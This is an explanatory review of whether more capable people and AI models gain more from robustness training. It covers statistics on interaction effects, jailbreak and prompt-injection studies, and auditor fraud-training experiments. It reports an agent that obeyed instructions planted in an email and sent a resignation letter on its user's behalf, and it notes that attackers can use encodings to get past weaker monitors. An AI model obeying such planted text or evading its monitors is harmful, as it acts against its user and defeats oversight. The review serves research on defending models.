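# Whether greater capability raises the payoff from robustness training, in people and in AI models

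## What would it mean for capability to raise the payoff from robustness training?

Robustness training teaches people or machines to resist deception and attack. Audit firms run courses on fraud, police forces teach investigators to look for signs of lying, and companies that build large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and increasingly carry out computer tasks) train them on attacks that have worked before. Trainees differ greatly in general ability. Some auditors know far more accounting than others, and some models are thousands of times larger than others. Whether abler trainees gain more from the same training affects how best to spend a training budget. For AI, it also bears on whether models become easier or harder to defend as they improve.

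The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) summarizes press reports that EY's auditors spent three years accepting screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of money in a Singapore bank. The auditors were qualified professionals, and a senior auditor at a rival firm called the check they apparently missed "equivalent to day-one training at audit school." EY later expanded its mandatory fraud training. *Corporate fraud* (Tapestry Networks, 2022), a summary of a meeting between EY executives and audit committee chairs, mentions more work on interviewing skills, case studies, and mentoring of junior auditors by experienced ones.

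The language model example is a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read a user's email and act on it. OpenAI trained another model to look for ways to misdirect the agent, and this automated attacker put an email containing instructions in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent's model against this class of attack and shipped the new version to all Atlas users.

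We can't tell from either example how much the training helped. EY also required data analytics in its audits of listed companies and set up a center to monitor whistleblower complaints and short-seller reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around its model in the same update. A former EY partner alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that the firm never closed the gaps Wirecard exposed, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025). EY has asked the judge to dismiss the case. More importantly, nobody gave the same training to a less able group of auditors or a smaller model, so there is nothing to compare the gains with.

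### Terms

Capability is general ability at tasks. Researchers measure it in people with tests of ability or knowledge, and in models by size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A much larger model may be only slightly better at a particular task. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models of 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, a 1,500-fold difference, to recognize spam, and the two scored at least 98% and 99% on ordinary email.

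Robustness is how well a person or model keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. An auditor who accepts a forged bank statement shows a lack of robustness, but one who merely adds up a column wrongly does not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US standards agency NIST, also excludes plain inaccuracy from its scope.

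Targeted robustness training teaches a person or model to resist a specific kind of deception or attack, unlike general education or general improvement of a model. The standard form for models is adversarial training, in which developers build inputs that make the model fail and train it to give the correct responses. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues optimized 200 new adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and clean data.

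The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked examples, on which the target fails. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model got right before the attack. If a model would have misfiled an email anyway, its mistake under attack is not evidence about robustness, and counting such mistakes would make weak models look easier to attack than they are.

Two kinds of attack on language models come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the person typing is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is the victim: someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, like the email in the Atlas demonstration. (The NIST glossary uses "prompt injection" more broadly, and calls the hidden sort "indirect.")

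An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimizes against a particular defense. Many researchers test defenses on a fixed collection of old attacks, which makes the defenses look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined two defenses against prompt injection, one that marks out trusted text and one that repeats the user's request. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but a search procedure that refined its attacks against each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time.

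### Three claims and a table

Someone who expects capable trainees to be safer may mean that capability protects by itself, that training protects, or that capability increases the protection training adds. Hypothetical attack success rates for two models illustrate the difference.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 20% |
| Large model | 40% | 5% |

In the "before" column, capability protects by itself, since attacks on the large model succeed half as often as attacks on the small one. Something like this has happened with prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes smarter models falling less often for bare instructions planted in a web page, and attackers responding with social engineering, the techniques con artists use. Each row shows that training also protects. Statisticians call these main effects. Strictly,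 a main effect is an average over the other factor, so here capability lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 22.5%, and training lowers it from 60% to 12.5%.

The claim that capability increases what training adds means that training lowers the rate more in the large model than in the small one. This difference between differences is called an interaction, and in a regression it is the coefficient on the product of capability and training. Educational psychologists have long studied the same thing in people as aptitude-treatment interaction.

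Capability can raise the payoff from robustness training without offering any protection of its own. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against both a small and a large model, and training cuts that to 60% for the small model and 20% for the large one. Size alone gave no protection, but training was three times as effective for the large model in percentage points. Capability can also protect without raising the payoff. If training takes the small model from 80% to 60% and the large one from 40% to 20%, the large model is harder to fool before and after training, but both improve by 20 points. So evidence about how easily able people or large models are fooled doesn't show whether capability makes training more effective.

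*Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) distinguishes an interaction between two treatments from "effect modification," where one treatment works differently in people with different traits, such as a particular gene. Ability in people is such a trait. A trial can randomly assign fraud training but not intelligence, so if abler trainees gain more, the reason might be motivation or experience that tends to accompany ability. Models allow a cleaner test. Pythia, one of the model families that Howe and colleagues used, comes in ten sizes with a consistent architecture and the same public training text, so comparing them comes close to varying size alone.

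### The answer depends on the measure

Which model in the table gained more from training depends on how we measure the gain. The small model gained more in percentage points, since its rate fell by 60 points and the large model's by 35. The large model gained more in relative terms, since its rate fell eightfold, from 40% to 5%, while the small model's fell fourfold.

A common compromise is to use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Training reduces the small model's odds of failure from 4 to 0.25, a change of 2.77 in log-odds. It reduces the large model's odds from 0.67 to 0.053, a change of 2.54. On this scale there is hardly any interaction, and the small model benefits slightly more.

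| Measure of the gain from training | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attack success rate, percentage points | 60 | 35 |
| Fall in attack success rate, as a ratio | 4 times | 8 times |
| Rise in share of attacks resisted, as a ratio | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Change in log-odds | 2.77 | 2.54 |
| Fall in points if the attacker gets ten tries | 11 | 59 |

The third row uses the same data as the second but counts the attacks the model withstood (20% rising to 80%, and 60% rising to 95%), which reverses the ranking. Log-odds give the same ranking whether one counts successful attacks or withstood ones. Percentage points have a different weakness, because the starting rate limits the possible gain. A model that starts with 40% of attacks succeeding cannot improve by 60 points, just as a trainee who already scores 90 on a test of spotting forgeries can gain only ten more.

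Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, work through a parallel case with simulated data on a company's mentoring program. Mentoring cut resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in relative risk reduction (76% against 30%) and in log-odds. They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor on-site staff, because that prevents more resignations. If the high on-site resignation rate is a temporary effect of a pandemic, mentoring remote staff may be the better investment.

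Something similar holds for models. Suppose a firm has two models that each face 1,000 one-off attacks a month, and it can afford to train only one. It should train the small one, which averts 600 failures instead of 350. But many attackers can try again. If each attempt is independent, ten tries defeat either untrained model more than 99% of the time. After training, ten tries defeat the small model 89% of the time and the large one 40%, so the large model gains far more, even in percentage points.

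Two attack success rates should be compared only if they are based on the same number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken ignoring this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. They ask that the rates estimate comparable quantities (what the attacker wants, what counts as success, what resources the attacker has) and that the procedure for judging success be accurate. Accuracy matters for measuring interactions because an automated judge that misses more of a large model's harmful answers than a small model's can make the large model falsely appear more robust.

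### Payoffs other than the size of the fall

Someone choosing a finished model may count its final robustness as the payoff, rather than how much training improved it. By that measure, the large model in the table does better, at 5% against 20%, partly because it was more robust before training.

A developer paying for the training will look at the gain per example or per unit of computation. Examples of new attacks can be scarce, which makes a model that learns from few of them valuable. But a larger model needs more computation to process each example, so it can gain more per example and less per unit of computation. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of training but more computation to reach the same robustness.

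The payoff can also be measured by how much more effort an attack takes after training. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved, and aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. Effort can be measured as the computing power an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate or, more crudely, as the number of tries. If attempts are independent, training raises the average number of tries needed for a first success from 1.25 to 5 for the small model and from 2.5 to 20 for the large one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set effort aside and give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense holds at all.

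Finally, any loss of usefulness has to be subtracted from the gain. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Real training produces a milder version of this, in which models refuse some harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety training ties stock refusals to the wording of harmful requests as well as to their meaning, so a model can also refuse a harmless request with similar wording, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

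### Sensitivity and response bias

People have the same problem. Imagine an auditor who reviews 100 fraudulent files and 100 honest ones. Before a training course, she flags 50 of the fraudulent files and 20 of the honest ones. Afterward, she flags 80 of the fraudulent files and 50 of the honest ones. She catches more fraud because she has become more suspicious of every file. A colleague who starts with the same results but ends up flagging 80 fraudulent files and 20 honest ones has become better at telling them apart.

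Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for such judgments, gives each component a number. Sensitivity is the ability to tell deceptive cases from honest ones, and response bias is a general readiness to call cases deceptive. With *H* for the share of deceptive cases flagged and *FA* for the share of honest cases flagged (false alarms):

- sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)
- response criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

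The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A lower *c* means the auditor accuses more readily. The first auditor's *d′* stays at 0.84 after the course, while her *c* falls from 0.42 to −0.42. Her colleague's *d′* doubles to 1.68.

Untrained people tend to err toward belief. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, found across 206 documents that judges correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Meissner and Kassin (2002) reported in *He's guilty!* that training and experience both seemed to make investigators more likely to answer "deceit," but neither improved their ability to tell lies from truths. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, later pooled 30 controlled studies and found that training improved accuracy on lies by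 0.42 standard deviations and barely changed accuracy on truths (0.06). If training had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen, so at least some of the gain looks like a better ability to tell lies from truths.

For a language model, refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the two formulas to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less, and in no consistent direction. Adversarial training differs from prompting, but its results can be ambiguous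 in the same way. If researchers test a large and a small model only on attacks, and training reduces the attack success rate more for the large model, that model may have learned to recognize attacks better or may just have become more inclined to refuse.

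## Does capability protect without targeted training?

Most of what psychologists know about how well untrained people resist deception comes from experiments on spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis pooled studies of 24,483 judges, who watched or listened to people and decided, without training or aids, whether each was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Police officers, psychiatrists and others whose work involves judging honesty did no better than anyone else.

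Some people score much higher than 54% in these experiments, but luck can produce such scores. Someone with a true accuracy of 54% who judges 20 statements will get 14 or more right about one time in nine. Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) used 247 samples of judges to estimate how much people differ after allowing for luck. The standard deviation in the share of lies detected was less than one percentage point, so even someone two standard deviations above average would catch fewer than two more lies in every hundred. People differed more in how readily they believed others. Intelligence and education can't make much difference to a skill that varies so little.

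However, the judges in these experiments couldn't make checks such as phoning a bank or comparing two sets of accounts, and knowledge may well matter more when such checks are possible.

### Two public competitions

AI models vary much more than people do in how easily attackers fool them. Some of the best evidence on whether more capable models are harder to fool comes from two public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and AI developers.

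*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts over a month to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. By the company's count, success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not proportionately harder to attack. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

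The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, measured the relationship between capability and robustness in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). It took attacks from this competition and compared their success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the differences in robustness.

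The second competition tested only indirect prompt injections, like the one in the Atlas demonstration. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

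Across the 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. GPQA score again accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 30% of the time if capability and vulnerability were unrelated. But 13 models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The 13 were also all leading models, and a narrow range of capability tends to weaken a correlation, much as height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players.

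Comparisons between individual models give mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, as one would expect if capability protects. From largest to smallest, the rates were 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

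The competition has limitations as evidence on this question. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and that number had no clear relationship with the success rate. Each attack ran only once, although the same attack on the same model often failed on a second run. The organizers switched off reasoning for ten of the models and took the GPQA scores from elsewhere, so the scores may overstate how capable the models were when people attacked them. They also asked for the developers' extra filters to be off, and showed attackers the whole conversation and the exact action to trigger. These choices probably inflated all the success rates, but it is less clear that they would change the models' ranking.

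### Developers' effort

UK AISI attributes strong defenses mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. For example, its experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a single jailbreak for each that would work on a wide range of requests for help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one system, because a publicly known method worked, and over 7 hours for the other, because they had to develop a new method.

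General ability does not usually change 40-fold in six months, but several companies had been adding defenses: training models to reason about safety rules, monitoring conversations in real time, and quickly fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. The comparison is between whole systems, including their monitors, so it doesn't isolate the models' own robustness. It also concerns biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and it has jailbroken every system it has tested.

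Capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not, an attacker can use that language or encoding to get past the monitor.

Very large models can be as vulnerable to jailbreaks as small ones. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against 13 kinds of jailbreak. On average, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, and just as often against Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion. They succeeded 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that some newer models did better because they were trained to reason about safety before answering and were extensively tested by outside attackers.

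Training can also weaken protection. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested published jailbreak templates on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of its training, during which its size stayed the same. With up to ten tries per request, the templates always worked on the raw model. They worked 50% of the time after training on example answers, the stage that introduces safety data. That rose to 67% after training on which of two answers is better, and to 90% after a final round on tasks with checkable answers.

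### Where size does help

Comparisons within one family of models are fairer. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent models of different sizes the same 400 harmful requests, wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, under attacks that used templates, requests rewritten by another model, or an automated search with access to the target's internals.

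| Attack | Family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, one try (Pal) | Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7, 72) | 71% | 51% | 13% |
| Templates, one try (Pal) | Llama 3 (1, 3, 70) | 66% | 54% | 17% |
| Templates, ten tries (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 7) | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Rewriting, ten tries (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 7) | 99% | 97% | 97% |
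| Search, ten steps (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 7) | 99% | 81% | 73% |

Model size made a large difference in Pal's results, a modest one against the automated search, and almost none against the simpler attacks when the attacker had ten tries. Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Templates beat it 51% of the time in Pal's study, which allowed one try, and 94% of the time in the other, which allowed ten. The extra tries are probably the main reason for the gap, although the requests and the judges also differed. If Pal's single-try success rate held for each of ten independent tries, templates would beat even the 72-billion-parameter model about 74% of the time.

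The search needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the largest of the three Qwen2.5 models as against the smallest. Most of the extra computation went to running a bigger model, because the search runs its target repeatedly and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest.

Much of the larger models' advantage in Pal's study was present before any jailbreak. Plain harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2% against the largest. Adding a jailbreak template multiplied the odds of success by between 6 and 18 for every model, with only a slight and uncertain tendency toward larger increases in smaller models.

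Pal gives several reasons for caution. The small models ran locally in compressed form, while the large ones ran on commercial servers, often with different settings for choosing words. The larger models were also newer or better aligned. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave way 25% of the time, less than half as often as a Llama model of similar size.

Other size comparisons are flat or uneven, as Howe and colleagues found for classifiers without adversarial training. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were middle-sized, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers a family of reward models (models that score other models' answers) that had apparently had no adversarial training. Inserted sentences fooled larger versions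 more often, though the middle-sized version was generally the hardest to fool. In *aiXamine* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters all scored between 98 and 100 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, too close to the maximum to show any benefit from size. The smallest outscored GPT-5, at 90, and Gemini 3, at 70.

Among the newest leading models, a developer's more capable models are often more robust, but robustness differs more between developers. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for attackers who get 15 tries. They succeeded 20% of the time against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, 30% against the less capable Terra, 44% against Luna, and 2% against Claude Opus 5. A newer version can also be less robust than its predecessor. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak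 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), two kinds of automated attack succeeded on 2.7% of requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.2% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) compares how leading models perform when their tasks are disrupted, not necessarily by attacks. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others. But two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold in their losses on one benchmark.

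### What these correlations cannot show

Some of the unevenness is chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models of one size the same safety training. They used 25 different collections of training text, with three training runs on each collection and two separate safety-training runs on each resulting model. The choice of text accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, differences between training runs on the same text for 32%, and the order of the examples in safety training for 19%. These shares have wide margins of error, but they suggest that about half the variation came from things developers wouldn't think of as choices. If a study has only one model at each size, a dip at the middle sizes could be real or could come from an unlucky training run.

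Scoring also introduces errors. Pal found that the automated judge agreed with a human less often on the more vulnerable models, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that smaller models' answers are slightly harder to judge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), a simple judge that looked for stock refusal phrases put attack success at 17% for Llama 3 and 41% for Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. The gap arose partly because the judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. A second judge, which assessed the content of the answers, put the two models at 17% and 18%. Across seven models, the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, which is fairly strong, but statistical significance with so few models would have required about −0.79.

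Better judges and more models would still not isolate the effect of training, because nearly every figure above comes from a finished model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions. Outsiders seldom see how robust the model was before that training.

Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time against any untrained model, and training cuts this to 40% in small models and 10% in large ones. If developers train both of two small models but only one of two large ones, the small models average 40% and the large ones 35%. A plot of attack success against size will then show almost no trend, even though training helps large models much more. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If training cuts the rate to 20% in every model, and developers train only the large ones, size will look highly protective even though it does nothing, either alone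 or by making training work better.

The second competition included a similar mix of models. Meta trained one of the 13, SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist prompt injection, and Google had hardened Gemini 2.5 against it, yet neither was among the most robust. Most developers don't disclose how much of this training they do. Comparing models within a family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies also choose which of their models get their most advanced safeguards. Opus may resist attacks better than Haiku because it is more capable, because Anthropic gave it more robustness training, or both.

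## Does training make auditors and fraud examiners better at detecting deception?

Researchers can train some auditors and not others, then give both groups the same accounts to examine, a comparison that outsiders can seldom make with AI models. These experiments show fairly consistently that training changes what auditors notice and how suspicious they are, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find fraud.

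### Suspicion, action and detection

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which they describe as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. Researchers disagree about whether a skeptical auditor should start out neutral, assuming neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, or with "presumptive doubt," expecting some dishonesty until the evidence rules it out. A review by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) of research from 2013 to 2015 describes an experiment in which auditors' presumptive doubt predicted their judgments about fraud better than their neutrality did. But in a survey that the review also covers, auditors who leaned toward presumptive doubt felt less suited to their jobs and were more inclined to leave.

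The best-known measure of skepticism as a lasting trait is a questionnaire that the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. People rate how far they agree with 30 statements on a six-point scale, so total scores run from 30 to 180. The statements cover six characteristics: a questioning mind, readiness to suspend judgment, a search for knowledge, an understanding of what motivates people, autonomy, and self-esteem. Autonomy and self-esteem are included because an auditor has to act on her doubts when a client or a superior objects. According to IFAC's review, auditors who score high on trait skepticism find more inconsistencies in audit files. But skepticism also varies with the situation, and when the risk in an audit rises, it increases more in auditors with low trait scores than in those with high scores.

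Training could affect an auditor's skeptical judgment, skeptical action, or detection of fraud. She shows skeptical judgment when she notices that a client's cash balance looks odd and rates the risk of fraud as high. She takes skeptical action when she then writes to the bank herself instead of accepting the client's screenshots. She detects the fraud only when the bank replies that the account doesn't exist and she concludes that the financial statements are false. Training that improves judgment may do nothing for action or detection, so it matters which of the three a study measured.

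### Training that raises suspicion

Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011), in *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism*, tested a university course on how people commit and uncover accounting fraud. Students gave higher ratings of fraud risk after the course, which the researchers took as a sign of greater skepticism. The improvement was still there seven months later, an unusually long follow-up for this kind of research.

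Untrained students generally rated fraud-risk factors as less relevant than a panel of experts did, while trained students rated them as more relevant. If the experts were right, the course seems to have made students overestimate the factors' relevance instead of underestimating it. An auditor who treats every warning sign as important will give high risk ratings to honest companies too.

Even 30 minutes of fraud training can help experienced auditors notice more warning signs. Lloyd Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012), in *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, studied 369 experienced auditors attending a 64-hour training program. For 30 minutes of the program, 143 learned about fraud risk while the other 226 learned about general weaknesses in companies' internal controls. All 369 then worked through a complex simulated audit containing 15 planted red flags.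 Those with fraud training found significantly more of the flags and knew more about fraud risk. Since the comparison group also received training, the gain is unlikely to come merely from extra attention or a break from routine. But the number of planted flags found doesn't show how many innocent details the same auditors would have marked as suspicious.

Changing a checklist can have a similar effect. Auditors traditionally look for fraud using the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalization. Some researchers would add the culprit's capability as a fourth element. In an experiment with 89 auditors, *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* (2015) found that an alternative model raised the auditors' ratings of fraud risk. As with the forensic accounting course, higher ratings are an improvement only where the actual risk is higher.

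Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, used a task with a correct answer. In analytical procedures, auditors compare a company's figures with what they would expect and try to explain anything unexpected, such as sales that grow by a fifth while shipping costs stay flat. Junior auditors increasingly do this work, but less well than managers and partners. The researchers taught one group to think in two steps, first coming up with many possible explanations and then ruling out the infeasible ones. Another group learned only the first step, and a control group learned neither.

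Auditors who learned only the first step produced more and better explanations. Learning both steps improved the explanations further and made the auditors more likely to produce and choose the correct one. This is better evidence of improved judgment than a higher risk rating, because auditors can't find the correct explanation just by being more suspicious. It is also less specific to deception, because the auditors learned a way of working through odd evidence, which often has an innocent cause.

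### From suspicion to a better audit

Auditors who see a risk often don't know what to do about it. Emory Business's *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment by Kathryn Kadous of Emory University and colleagues. Auditors with better access to information about a serious weakness in a client's controls designed worse audits, proposing changes that tended to be inefficient and ineffective at detecting the fraud. More information did not help because the auditors had trouble choosing the tests.

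Other studies have found auditors failing at the earlier stage. IFAC's review describes an experiment in which auditors were generally insensitive to a red flag, and a prompt to help them identify it worked only if they had already rated the client's fraud risk as high. That limits the usefulness of prompts, since a client that hides fraud well may look low-risk. The review also found few studies of how training might develop skepticism, but many on what hinders it.

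Boritz, Kochetova-Kozloski and Robinson (2015), in *Are Fraud Specialists Relatively More Effective than Auditors at Modifying Audit Programs*, asked fraud specialists and auditors to plan an audit of a company whose revenue might be fraudulent. When they chose from a standard list of procedures, the specialists picked about as many as the auditors did, and their choices were no more effective. The specialists added more procedures of their own, which were marginally more effective than the auditors' additions but, on the whole, less efficient. They also asked for a significantly smaller increase in the time budget for the added work, although they wanted to do more of it. On this evidence, specialists have a small advantage in thinking of tests that aren't on the standard list.

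Enget (2015), in *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments*, gave 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals two cases, one with a financial statement fraud and one without, and compared their answers with those of a benchmark panel. Participants with fraud certificates assessed fraud risk better but did not make better changes to the audit plan. They tended to over-audit, planning more work than the panel thought necessary. Participants with direct experience of fraud tasks made more effective plans. The sample is small, particularly the forensic group, but the results fit the pattern in Boritz and colleagues' study. Formal knowledge of fraud mostly affects how auditors judge risk, while choosing an effective response seems to depend on practice.

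### Why experienced auditors miss fraud

Auditing experience doesn't necessarily include experience with fraud. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases to review. All four described real companies that had committed financial fraud, but the partners didn't know this. Many failed to detect the manipulation, and a few succeeded consistently.

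The researchers' explanation begins with how rarely an auditor detects fraud. A partner who works on five audits a year, with fraud in 2% of them, encounters one fraud every ten years on average. If she misses it, she may never find out. Twenty years of work can therefore teach her almost nothing about dishonest accounts, even as she learns a great deal about honest ones. Johnson and colleagues think the successful partners had gained powerful rules of thumb from experience with deception.

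Auditors do get quick feedback when they suspect an honest client, because the extra work strains the budget and annoys the people paying for the audit. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, collect evidence on these pressures, including a finding that supervisors gave lower evaluations to auditors who investigated fraud risks skeptically. They argue that auditors gradually learn to avoid false alarms rather than to judge accurately, and that they don't notice much of this happening. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that a bright new auditor tends to "see fraud where it doesn't exist" and learns over time not to raise false alarms.

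The evidence that skepticism declines with experience is mixed. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* (Payne and Ramsay, 2005) found that staff auditors, the most junior rank, were more skeptical than the seniors just above them. It measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was. IFAC's review concludes that experience generally makes auditors more skeptical. But one study in the review found that, among people with low to average trait scores, skepticism starts high, falls in the middle years and recovers by the time they are experienced managers. If so, Payne and Ramsay's seniors may have been in those middle years.

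Hobson and colleagues then tested whether a short instruction could counteract the habit of overlooking fraud. They recruited 31 current and retired auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them partners or directors. Each judged excerpts from four earnings calls, in which a chief executive answers analysts' questions about the company's results. The excerpts came from ten companies, five of which later had to restate their results in circumstances suggesting fraud. The fraudulent and honest companies had similar financial warning signs, so the auditors couldn't just pick the ones with worse numbers. Half of the auditors also read that people feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue, and that signs of this discomfort can help reveal deception, but they received no list of signs to look for.

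The auditors made 121 usable judgments. The table gives their accuracy, and the sensitivity and response criterion that follow from it.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies judged correctly | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies judged correctly | 83% | 72% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Response criterion, *c* | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain in catching fraud came from greater readiness to suspect it. If the instruction had lowered the criterion by this much but left sensitivity at 0.78, the auditors would have caught about 64% of the frauds. The rise in sensitivity accounts for the remaining six points of the gain. These figures are rough, because each percentage rests on about 30 judgments. The fall in accuracy on honest companies wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real fall of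 11 points.

Other evidence suggests that the instruction did more than make auditors suspicious of every company. In their notes on possible red flags, auditors who received the instruction wrote more about the fraudulent companies than those who did not (an average of 361 characters against 255), though this difference was only marginally significant. The two groups wrote almost the same amount on the honest companies (169 against 170). The instructed auditors were also better at identifying the sentences that concerned the fraud, which would help them decide what to test next.

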